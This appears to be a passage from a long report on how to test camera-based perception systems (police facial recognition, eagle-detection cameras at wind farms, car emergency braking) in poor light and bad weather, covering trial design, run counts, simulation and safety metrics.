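In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory used the same video to test Apollo 4, a rival system made by Corsight and used by Essex Police. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the results at a threshold of 55, the similarity score a match must reach to trigger an alert.

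| Deployment in 2022 | Recognised by NeoFace | Recognised by Apollo 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 90% | 84% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 83% | 85% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 89% | 93% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 94% | 91% |
| All five | 89% | 89% |

Reusing the video made the comparison between the two products fairer, but it also meant that the newer test included no bad weather.

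The rates varied by about ten points between deployments, although all of them took place in sunshine. Crowding explains some of this. NeoFace recognised 91% of participants when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, but 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised 91% of participants taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of their faces. The difficulty of a scene also depends on the software, since 7 July was Apollo 4's worst day but an ordinary day for NeoFace.

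This variation would complicate any trial in poor light. If a system recognised 80% of people on a gloomy evening, testers couldn't confidently blame the light, because the rate might have been almost as low on a crowded sunny afternoon. They would need to repeat the walks at the same place by day, with similar crowds and the same camera settings.

### Chelmsford

Essex Police also commissioned a live trial from the University of Cambridge. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold of 55. It missed 49%, compared with 11% in the laboratory's test.

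Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if only half of the actors were on the watchlist and each walked past once, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The threshold doesn't explain the gap either, since the laboratory still measured 83% at a stricter setting of 63.

Light might explain part of the difference. The laboratory's video came from sunny summer days, while the Cambridge research ran from January to June 2025, so some of the actors may have walked past in duller conditions. The cameras' height and angle, the software version or the watchlist photographs may also have differed. The laboratory used sharp, evenly lit photographs taken on the day of the walks, which probably made recognition easier than old custody photographs would have.

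Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that environmental conditions affected performance in both studies, but gives no figures for light or weather. The Chelmsford result is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the 89% figure, though it is only weak evidence about what caused the misses.

The supplier had given the force other scores before the force bought the system. Essex Police (2026) lists July 2022 results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Homeland Security. Both are respected testers, but their results still served as a vendor benchmark, in the sense used for cars, because the supplier selected them. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports a claim that the software tolerates low light and steep camera angles. Testers could check that claim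 by logging the light level and camera angle for every walk.

The choice of test also affected how the police set up the system. Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, which recommended a threshold below 55. The police chief scientific adviser used the laboratory's figures to calculate that lowering the threshold to 51 would increase identifications by only 1.7 percentage points, which might not justify the extra false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55. However, the adviser's estimate was based on tests in summer sunshine. If dim light reduces the similarity scores of genuine matches, more of them could fall just below 55, and a lower threshold would identify more people than the adviser expected.

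### Few false alerts, unknown misses

On false alerts, the independent tests agree much better with the police and company figures. Essex Police recorded one false alert in 383,356 match attempts in its early deployments. The laboratory expected about one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, or roughly seven over the same number of attempts. Its estimate is imprecise because it rests on seven false alerts involving three people, but both rates are far below the police guideline of one in 1,000. The Cambridge trial also found that false identifications were extremely rare.

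Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match after deployments resumed in April 2026. This favourable figure leaves out faces the system should have matched but didn't, and a camera that could see nothing would also produce no false matches.

Essex Police's published deployment records have the same gap. They give the number of faces, alerts and false alerts for each deployment. One deployment produced 16 alerts from 11,776 faces and another produced three from 22,101, a tenfold difference in the alert rate. Poor light could explain the lower rate, but so could fewer wanted people passing the cameras that day.

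Essex Police attributed its four false alerts to poor-quality images and worked with the supplier to make the software reject such images automatically. This is a sensible way to protect people from mistaken stops, but in fog or at dusk it could also make the system discard more faces of people on the watchlist, and those misses would not appear in the records.

The same count of false alerts can produce very different error rates. In London's earlier trials, only eight of 42 matches were correct, an error rate of 81%, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The police instead divided the errors by all the faces scanned and reported 0.1%.

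### Eagles at wind farms

IdentiFlight is a camera system that detects and classifies birds near wind turbines so that operators can stop the blades when an eagle approaches. The American Wind Wildlife Institute's *Technology Innovation Program Test of Identiflight* (2018) summarises an independent trial that the institute carried out in 2016.

McClure, Martinson and Allison (2018) compared the cameras with human observers at a working wind farm, and had independent experts classify the birds in the photographs. IdentiFlight detected 96% of the bird flights that the observers detected, and more than six times as many birds in total. It mistook nine of 149 eagles (6%) for other birds, and 287 of 1,013 other birds (28%) for eagles. The first error can lead to an eagle's death, while the second stops a turbine unnecessarily and loses some electricity.

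The human observers were a weak reference, since their ability to detect birds fell sharply with distance and towards the west, perhaps because of low afternoon sun, though terrain could also be the cause. The 96% therefore applies only to birds that a person could detect, which tended to be closer.

Haze would make this problem worse. Suppose 60 birds fly nearby and 40 fly far away. The observers detect 50 of the near birds and none of the far ones, while the cameras detect 57 near birds and ten far ones. If the cameras detect 48 of the observers' 50 birds, they score 96% against the observers but have detected only 67% of all the birds. Comparing the cameras with human observers can't reveal how many distant birds the cameras miss, because the haze hides those birds from the observers too.

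GPS tags on birds provide a better reference because they don't depend on visibility. U.S. Department of Energy (2019) describes a larger evaluation at wind farms in Wyoming and Oregon, which used tagged eagles at the Wyoming site to estimate an "absolute detection rate". A tag can show that an eagle flew past in haze even if both the cameras and the observers missed it. However, researchers can tag only a few birds, and those may not fly past often in bad weather.

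The department funded the evaluation, which ran from May 2017 to December 2020, according to the Renewable Energy Wildlife Institute's *Evaluating the effectiveness of a camera-based detection system on eagles*. The institute led a team that included wind developers and technology manufacturers, but an ecological consultancy worked with the institute to evaluate performance independently. The evaluation plan covered a range of environmental conditions, so it is closer to a weather trial than the police tests, which were held in sunny weather.

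Drones can also serve as a reference. The American Wind Wildlife Institute's *Evaluating a Commercial-Ready Technology for Raptor Detection and Deterrence* (2018) describes a California trial of DTBird, a system that detects birds with cameras and tries to scare them away with sound. Researchers flew drones past it to estimate how often and at what distance it detected them. A drone can repeat a known route, much as a robotic platform repeats a pedestrian's path on a track. But pilots generally don't fly drones in thick fog, heavy rain or strong wind, and drones don't flap their wings as eagles do.

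### Whether fewer eagles die

Operators buy these systems to prevent deaths, so counting dead eagles is a more direct test than measuring the detection rate. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) found in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* that deaths fell by 85% after a site installed IdentiFlight, a decline of 4.91 eagles a year relative to a control site. The control helps rule out other explanations, such as fewer eagles visiting the region that year.

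IdentiFlight's own *Performance and Validation* advertises a similar result, an 82% reduction compared with human observers at a wind farm in Wyoming. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the company took that figure from an independent study, not its own tests. Still, citing independent research is a good way for a company to support its claims, and the 2022 re-analysis makes the result more credible.

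Neither percentage indicates how well the system works in poor visibility. Eagles fly mainly by day, so the trials barely test the cameras in darkness. Deaths are also too rare to compare across weather conditions. If a wind farm without the system kills six eagles a year and 2% of those deaths happen in fog, researchers would expect one death in fog about every eight years. Even a system that failed completely in fog could reduce total deaths by more than 80%.

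### The limits of a fixed view

A fixed camera can stay in place through a whole year of weather, next to a light meter and a visibility sensor, so testers don't have to book a track and wait for fog. They can save the video and later run new software on footage of the same foggy morning. They can also add a second sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, to record objects that the main camera misses.

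The choice of second sensor depends on the product. Many wildlife cameras take a picture only when a heat sensor detects movement, and at night they light the animal with an infrared flash. If a fox fails to trigger the camera, there is no picture, so testing the recognition software on saved pictures won't reveal the miss. A second camera that records continuously and works in the dark could reveal it.

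For cameras that look for wildfire smoke, false alarms are easier to measure than missed fires. Fog and low cloud can resemble smoke, and a camera on a hill may record plenty of both in a season, while real fires are much rarer. Testers can light small controlled fires, but usually in calm, safe weather, not in the strong winds that make early detection most urgent.

A year of video from one camera is evidence about only one place. In Britain, a north-facing camera will never have the midwinter sun in its picture, while a south-west-facing one may have it there every clear afternoon for weeks. The street lamps, background and pole height also stay the same, so thousands more passes would make the miss rate more precise but no more applicable to the next street. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Detection and Deterrent System* (2025) describes later DTBird work that addressed this by adding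 a site in Washington state to the Californian one and analysing results across sites. Police forces could do the same by repeating the barcode walks in several towns, on winter evenings as well as summer afternoons.

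## Choosing the test conditions and the number of runs

Undirected driving is a poor way to test a perception system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a calculation that demonstrating an autonomous car is safe would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. A trial of a few hundred runs can still find serious failures, but only if the tester picks conditions in which failures are likely or especially harmful and doesn't conclude too much from successful runs.

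### Listing and weighting the conditions

The list of test conditions starts with the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends it to work. *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, an overview of the British standards body BSI's guide to describing these domains, says the guide covers how to specify rain and wind that vary over space and time. The guide is for self-driving cars. For emergency braking, a tester may find only a warning in the owner's manual, without figures, that heavy rain or low sun can impair the sensors.

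The list should also include conditions slightly outside the domain. If a maker rules out fog with a visibility below 100 m, a run at 80 m will show whether the system detects that visibility is too poor and warns the driver. If it gives no warning, it fails the run even if the car stops in time.

No budget covers the whole list, so the tester has to rank the conditions by exposure (how often the system meets them) and harm (how serious a failure would be). Suppose 15 of every 100 encounters with pedestrians happen on dry, lit streets and two happen on wet, unlit roads. If a pedestrian the system misses is ten times as likely to die on the unlit roads, where people drive faster, the lit streets score 15 × 1 = 15 and the unlit roads score 2 × 10 = 20, so the unlit roads should get more of the runs even though the system meets them less often.

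Crash records can help in choosing test conditions because they combine exposure and harm, but they mostly show where human drivers fail. A camera may also fail in conditions that people handle well. A tester should therefore keep some runs for conditions in which the sensor's physics gives reason to expect problems, even if few people have crashed in them.

Feasibility also affects which conditions are tested. According to Palao and colleagues, Euro NCAP's working group judged robustness tests by whether they were relevant to real crashes, challenged current systems, and could be repeated by a laboratory. The group's working draft, a grid called the "Crash Avoidance Mega-Matrix", listed low sun for almost every frontal-collision scenario. Euro NCAP now relies on manufacturers' evidence for low sun and some other conditions. It is sensible to consider repeatability when deciding how to test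 a condition, but poor repeatability is a bad reason to exclude the condition from independent testing.

### Choosing levels and measuring them

Each condition needs to be tested at several levels, such as dry, moderate rain and heavy rain. Badly spaced levels can miss the one that matters most. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, simulated a car approaching a stop sign in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects hiding the sign. They placed the sun 57° above the horizon, 23° above it or 10° below it. These positions covered day and night but not a sun just above the road, where glare is worst. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used finer steps and included a sun 10° above the horizon.

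They also set the fog as a percentage, which is a simulator setting rather than a visibility in metres. Physical test sites have a similar problem, because the rain that falls can differ from the equipment's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two rain facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN. With the equipment set to 50 mm an hour, about 31 mm an hour fell at CARISSMA and 39 at PAVIN. At PAVIN's highest setting, 175 mm an hour, the measured rate was 139.

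Rain also varies within a single facility. Xia and colleagues measured 45 points in a sprayed area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. At the same setting, the spray along one path was equivalent to 11.5 mm an hour of real rain, and along another to 8.3 mm. A sensor on the first path would face almost 40% more rain than one on the second, so a single gauge at the edge of the track isn't enough.

Testers should therefore use instruments on every run to record rainfall along the car's path, meteorological optical range for fog, and light in lux at both the target and the camera. For low sun, they need the sun's height and its angle to the car's heading, which they can calculate from the time and place. With these figures, someone else can repeat the test, and the tester can regroup the runs if the labels turn out to be misleading.

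The levels can be sampled from intervals instead of set at round numbers. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that first covers the combinations of broad intervals and then draws exact values within them, often from real-world probability distributions. With such a distribution, most runs in a rain interval of 5 to 15 mm an hour would use the lighter rain, which drivers meet more often.

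### Nine runs in place of 81

Testing each condition separately misses failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated tests is adequate, counts pairs of features as well as single ones because driving failures often arise from interactions between features.

Leaving out one combination of conditions can make an interaction impossible to measure. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) uses images of a red car and a pedestrian dummy on a Virginia test road, taken at distances of up to 250 m. The images cover clear daylight and three conditions with 64 mm of rain an hour: day, night, and night under street lamps. Without images from a clear night, they can show how much worse a detector does on a rainy night than on a rainy day, but not whether rain harms detection more in the dark than in daylight.

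The obvious remedy is to test every combination, but the number grows quickly. Suppose a tester wants to know how pedestrian AEB copes with rain, ambient light, headlamp glare and clothing, and chooses three levels of each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Dry | 10 mm/h | 30 mm/h |
| Ambient light | Over 2,000 lux | 20 lux | Under 1 lux |
| Headlamp glare | None | Low beams | High beams |
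| Clothing | Mid-grey | Black | High-visibility |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, or 405 runs if the tester repeats each one five times. A covering array is a much shorter list. In an array of strength two, every pair of levels from any two factors appears in at least one run. If every pair appears equally often, the array is also orthogonal. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. For four factors at three levels, nine runs are enough:

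| Run | Rain | Ambient light | Headlamp glare | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Over 2,000 lux | None | Mid-grey |
| 2 | Dry | 20 lux | Low beams | Black |
| 3 | Dry | Under 1 lux | High beams | High-visibility |
| 4 | 10 mm/h | Over 2,000 lux | Low beams | High-visibility |
| 5 | 10 mm/h | 20 lux | High beams | Mid-grey |
| 6 | 10 mm/h | Under 1 lux | None | Black |
| 7 | 30 mm/h | Over 2,000 lux | High beams | Black |
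| 8 | 30 mm/h | 20 lux | None | High-visibility |
| 9 | 30 mm/h | Under 1 lux | Low beams | Mid-grey |

Testing every pair of factor levels, rather than every full combination, saves more runs as the number of factors increases. Thirteen factors with three levels each have about 1.6 million combinations, but an array of 27 runs covers every pair.

The drawback is that the nine runs include only nine of the 27 combinations of any three factors. Run 9 has heavy rain and darkness, run 3 has darkness and high beams, and run 7 has heavy rain and high beams, but no run has all three. A car that fails only when all three occur together would pass every run. Swapping levels to include this combination would drop another, so if a failure depends on three particular levels, there is a one-in-three chance that the table includes that combination.

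An array of strength three covers every combination of three factors, but it needs at least 27 runs here. Adding a few cells by hand usually takes fewer runs. Heavy rain, darkness and high beams are a good candidate because their effects can compound, as drops on the windscreen spread the glare across the image when the pedestrian already has very little contrast. A tester might also add a combination that appears in crash reports or owners' complaints, one with a high score for exposure and harm, or one at the edge of the operational design domain. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends a similar mixture of an array that covers pairs or triples of the influential factors and extra cases at the boundaries.

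Low sun and darkness can't occur together, so low sun needs its own array. Run 7 uses high beams in daylight, which probably have little effect on a camera, but the run is still useful because it is the only one that combines heavy rain with black clothing.

An array is good at detecting failures but poor at identifying their causes. If the car hits the dummy in run 9, the cause could be the rain, the darkness, the glare or some combination of them. The tester should then repeat that run's conditions, removing one factor at a time.

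In the NIST simulations, when an ambulance partly hid the stop sign on a clear day, the detectors as a group did not detect the sign with confidence until the car was within about 13.5 m of it, although the car needed 25.6 m to stop. With the same ambulance at night, in cloud, rain and fog, that distance fell to 11 to 12 m. The ambulance alone accounts for most of the delay, although Vassilev and colleagues present the night case as an example of compounding weather.

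### Raising the severity until the system fails

Testing at a single level of fog doesn't distinguish between cars if they all pass or all fail. A severity ladder avoids this by starting with mild conditions and making them worse step by step until the system fails. Testers can then compare cars by their thresholds, such as the thickest fog in which each car still stops. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance in simulation, uses this approach with image distortions, starting each one at low intensity and increasing it.

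For fog, the tester should use the fog law to choose the visibility steps. A pedestrian 40 m away keeps 55% of the original contrast when the visibility V is 200 m, 30% at 100 m and 9% at 50 m. If the car stops at a visibility of 100 m but not at 50 m, the tester can try 70 m, which leaves 18%. From there, a simple rule is to thicken the fog after every success and thin it after every failure. Most runs then fall near the point where the car fails half the time, where they are most informative.

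The method assumes that a harsher setting is always harder for the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* advises testers to respect such relationships where they know them to hold, and gives the example that lower friction is never less demanding. The assumption is less reliable for perception, since a car may do worse at dusk than at night if its headlamps haven't come on yet.

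Test equipment can also make it hard to compare results across increasingly severe conditions. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which lidar returned fewer points from a target as artificial rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changing the nozzles between levels, which altered the size and spread of the drops. If a car performs better in worse artificial weather, testers should first check how that weather was produced. Repeating a mild condition at the end of the day also helps show whether a dirty lens or a warm sensor has changed the results.

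On real roads, the safety driver often ends the run before the system has failed. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes a platform that mixes real cars with virtual traffic, notes that drivers who don't trust a system take over too often, so the test doesn't reveal the system's limits. The results understate the system's performance if these takeovers count as failures and overstate it if they are left out. Soft targets on a closed track let the driver wait longer before taking over.

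### How many runs are enough

Five runs without a failure sound reassuring but prove little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a streak only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
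|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AAA made five runs in each condition at night. A car that stops in all five could therefore still hit the pedestrian up to 45% of the time. With more runs, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

The figures assume no failures. Allowing one failure raises the 59 runs to 93 and the 299 to 473. The tester must also set the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a good streak by luck. When a system passes only some runs, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends reporting a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works fairly well with small samples. For 16 successes in 20 runs, the interval is 58% to 92%.

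These limits apply only to the condition tested. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, likewise says that a setting chosen under one condition has to be tested under another to find out whether it also meets the performance target there. To show a failure rate below 5% in each of the array's nine cells, a tester would need 59 runs without a failure in each cell, or 531 in total.

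Few independent testers can do 299 runs for each condition. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a track trial with one self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. About eight people took half a day to set up and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. At that pace, 299 runs for a single condition would take 12 half-days, not counting weather delays.

With a small budget, it is better to test in two stages. In the first, the tester makes about three runs in each cell of the array. If the car fails 70% of the time in a cell, three runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure, but if it fails 10% of the time, the chance is only 27%. In the second stage, the tester uses the remaining runs on the cells where the car failed and on those where even a rare failure would be serious.

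Comparisons between cars also need more runs than most trials provide. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a car that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 30% of the time, a tester needs about 60 runs with each. Establishing a very large difference takes far fewer runs, as AAA's day and night runs with the Honda Accord showed.

### Why one car can't stand for the model

The formula applies only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs with one car are not, because they share the same camera, windscreen and calibration. Suppose one car in ten leaves the factory with a slightly misaligned camera and always fails in the dark. A tester who buys a single car has a 90% chance of getting a good one, and would then learn nothing about the others from 299 clean runs. By the same calculation as for runs, the tester would need 29 cars to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad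 one.

In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent runs the data are worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs with each car, and r is the correlation between runs with the same car, from 0 if all the cars behave alike to 1 if each car always gives the same result. If r is 0.2, 60 runs with one car give about as much information as five independent runs, while five runs with each of 12 cars give about as much as 33. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and testers can measure r only by testing several cars of the same model.

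Results can vary a great deal between runs with the same car. In one scenario of the 2020 track trial, the closest the car came to the dummy ranged from 3 to 14 m over five runs. Repeated runs are needed to measure that variation, but they estimate the reliability of that one car rather than of the car model as a whole.

A tester who can afford only 60 runs would learn more about a car model by splitting them among two or three cars from different dealers than by using one car for every run. The same applies to weather. Twenty runs on one foggy evening all have the same fog and the same damp windscreen, so five runs on each of four foggy evenings are better evidence about fog.

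### Published, random or undisclosed conditions

If testers publish the exact conditions in advance, manufacturers can prepare for them. Testers partly intend this, as with the IIHS night ratings, but publishing the conditions also makes it easier to tune a car to the test, which Euro NCAP suspected some manufacturers of doing.

Manufacturers have reasonable objections to secret conditions. Engineers choose a car's sensors years before it goes on sale, so they can't design for a requirement they learn about afterwards. If a car fails in conditions that nobody else can reproduce, the manufacturer can't fix the fault or contest the result. A secret test could also go well beyond the car's operational design domain or use conditions that favour one brand. Palao and colleagues accept part of this case, defending Euro NCAP's gradual introduction of robustness tests partly because it gives the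 industry a clear and predictable roadmap.

Random selection from a published range answers most objections on both sides, and Euro NCAP already uses it for its dry-weather verification tests. An independent tester could do the same for weather by publishing the ranges of rain, light and glare, then drawing combinations at random shortly before the trial. Every car in a round would face the same combinations to keep the comparison fair, and each round would use a new draw. The tester would publish the measured conditions afterwards. Someone outside the organisation could make the draw to rule out favouritism.

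Keeping the range itself secret is harder to justify for a rating, but it makes sense for research. If the aim is to discover unknown failures, nobody needs advance notice, and a surprising result can lead to a published test later. A published severity ladder also reduces the need for secrecy, because a maker that prepares for every step has to improve the system across the whole range, as the tester intends.

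The choice between repeatable and realistic conditions depends partly on how many runs a tester can do. Natural weather adds variation, and if the spread of the results doubles, the tester needs four times as many runs for the same precision. But more runs can't correct a condition that is wrong in the same way every time. If a chamber's drops are too small, even a thousand runs will only measure performance in unrealistic rain more precisely.

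*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of practitioners at several companies that build automated cars, reports that these companies start with simulation because it is controllable and easy to scale up. They then move to proving grounds to test real sensors and vehicles, and to public roads for situations that the simulation may not represent. An independent tester can do something similar by comparing cars under controlled rain and then making fewer runs in natural rain. If the cars rank differently in natural rain, the artificial rain has probably left out something important.

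### Searching in simulation first

Simulation can help a tester choose which conditions are worth the expense of a field trial. In an adaptive search, a program runs a batch of scenarios, scores how close each one came to a crash, and creates the next batch by combining and altering the most dangerous ones. This puts a larger share of the runs near failures than a fixed grid of conditions would.

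Realistic simulators are slow. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) combined a detailed simulator with a simpler one that ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast. They first ran a sample of scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree on whether the car failed. During the search, they ran a scenario in the fast simulator if the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

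The method was tested on two driving systems in three scenarios, one of which was emergency braking for a pedestrian. On average it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and all of them were confirmed in that simulator. It also needed 31% fewer detailed simulations.

The search in the braking scenario varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off, but not the weather. Adding weather would probably reduce the advantage of using the fast simulator, which gives the driving software the exact position of every object, even in fog. The two simulators would give different results in exactly those scenarios where fog causes the software to miss an object, so the program would have to run many more scenarios in the detailed simulator.

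Even a detailed simulator may reproduce glare poorly. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, propose a way to match each test to an environment that can reproduce it. In their example, a fixed camera checks for people behind a truck reversing up to a loading bay. When the sun is no more than 10° above the horizon and within 10° of a particular compass direction, they rate the simulator's fidelity as low and assign the test to a scale-model truck with a real camera.

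A search is useful for field trials only if the failures it finds also occur in reality. In the 2020 track trial, researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, and the car came too close in 2% of them. They took seven versions to the track, including two in which the simulation had predicted a failure. A random choice of seven would have had an 87% chance of including no unsafe versions. The real car came too close in five of the eight runs with a predicted failure, including one collision, and in one of the 15 runs predicted to be safe.

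Another trial found similar agreement on failures. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) searched for faults in a drone's control software and reproduced four of six in real flights. The development team had found only one of the faults in 18 months of ordinary testing, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. Neither trial involved bad weather, and the drone's faults were in its control logic, not its vision.

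A simulated pass is much weaker evidence than a simulated failure. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, searched for patches of image noise that would make a small camera-guided robot leave its track. They then tried 60 of these patterns on the physical robot and compared the outcomes with two simulated runs of each:

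| | Real robot failed | Real robot passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation predicted a pass | 28 | 31 |

The simulation was right 95% of the time when it predicted a failure, but the real robot failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulation predicted a pass. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably made failures more likely, and the tests used patches of noise rather than rain or fog. Still, a tester who ran field trials only on the predicted failures would never discover the failures that the simulation missed.

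A field trial should therefore include some randomly chosen conditions that the simulation predicts are safe. With 30 runs, a tester might spend 20 on predicted failures and ten on predicted passes. If the simulator were as unreliable about passes as Sohail's, those ten runs would very likely expose it, because the chance of all ten going well would be less than one in 500. But ten clean runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% among the predicted passes, so they wouldn't prove that the simulator is accurate.

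## Choosing what to measure

AAA counted collisions, Perez and colleagues measured how often a sensor detected its target at each distance, and Mahin and colleagues calculated average precision over separate images. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so a tester has to decide before the first run what will count as a failure.

### Why images are the wrong unit

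A pedestrian crossing in front of a car is one potential collision but appears in dozens of images. Per-image scores count each appearance as a separate object, so scattered misses and one long gap can produce the same score. If a detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of images at random, the chance that it misses ten in a row is only about 0.01%. But misses in bad weather are seldom random. A dark coat against a wet road looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again, even if its overall recall is no worse than 60%.

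Per-image scores also don't reflect which object the detector missed. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a junction while an undetected car came from the left on a collision course. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles. Their own safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the two cars converged. They used an artificial detector whose errors they could control, so the example doesn't show how often real detectors fail like this, but in any busy scene the F1-score can stay high when the detector misses one dangerous vehicle.

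Distance makes a similar difference. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. They therefore calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the missed object. If the object moves at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

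a = u² / (2 × (R − u·t))

where u is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h) and with a delay of 0.3 s, an object 50 m ahead requires gentle braking of 1.1 m/s². At 10 m it requires 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Kaul and colleagues also follow each error over time. In one recording, a detector failed to match a real car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the miss never required braking harder than 2.4 m/s² because both cars were slowing down.

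A better unit for safety is the encounter, which begins when a road user could come into the car's path and ends when the car has passed, stopped or hit them. The tester counts a miss if the system hasn't detected the road user by the last moment when braking would prevent a collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a score based on similar principles, which penalises undetected objects on a collision course and takes detection time into account.

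The tester has to define an encounter in advance, because the definition affects the miss rate. On Euro NCAP's field data form, manufacturers count only "relevant" objects, those whose distance, sideways position and movement could trigger emergency braking. This is sensible, but it leaves manufacturers some choice about which objects to count. A manufacturer that leaves out pedestrians still standing at the kerb will probably report a better detection rate than one that includes them.

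### How far ahead the system must detect

To judge whether a detection came in time, a tester needs the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at v metres per second covers v·t metres before its brakes act and another v²/(2a) while braking. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², a cautious figure for a wet road, the stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v²/10

At a speed of v m/s, the car needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is about 91 m at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). If fog cuts the detection distance to 50 m, the car can stop in time only at speeds up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). Above that speed, it hits a stationary object even if the system works perfectly after detecting it.

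| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed if detection comes at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 26 m | No impact |
| 72 km/h | 50 m | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 37 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 73 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 100 km/h |

On a dry road that allows braking at 1 g, the car would need only 53 m to stop from 100 km/h. A detection distance therefore means little without the car's speed and the road's grip, and a trial in fog on a dry road will make a system look safer than it would be on a wet one.

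The average detection distance can mislead too. If a system detects a pedestrian at 70 m in half the runs and at 30 m in the other half, the average is 50 m, but a car at 72 km/h would fail to stop in time in half of them. A more useful figure is the distance by which the system had detected the pedestrian in 95% of runs, provided there are enough runs to estimate it.

A car that controls its own speed can compensate for fog by slowing down. In 2021, UN experts working on rules for automated lane keeping at higher speeds considered forward detection ranges and ways for a car to adapt its speed when its detection range or braking deteriorates, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. A field trial could measure whether a car slows down enough by recording the share of time in fog when it was going too fast to stop within its detection distance. This measure wouldn't suit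 emergency braking systems, because the driver chooses the speed.

Errors in an object's estimated position also affect the margin. If the software places a stopped lorry 2 m too near, the car stops short, but if it places the lorry 2 m too far away, the car may hit it. Scores based on overlap penalise both errors equally. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that treats placing an object too far away as the more dangerous error.

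### Perception alone or the whole product

Detection distance measures perception, but to measure harm, a tester has to observe the whole car. The simplest measure is whether the car avoided the collision. If it didn't, the tester can record its speed at impact. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2025) defines relative impact speed as the car's speed minus the target's at the moment of contact. For a pedestrian crossing at right angles, this is the car's speed. Speed reduction is the car's speed at the start of the test minus its speed at contact.

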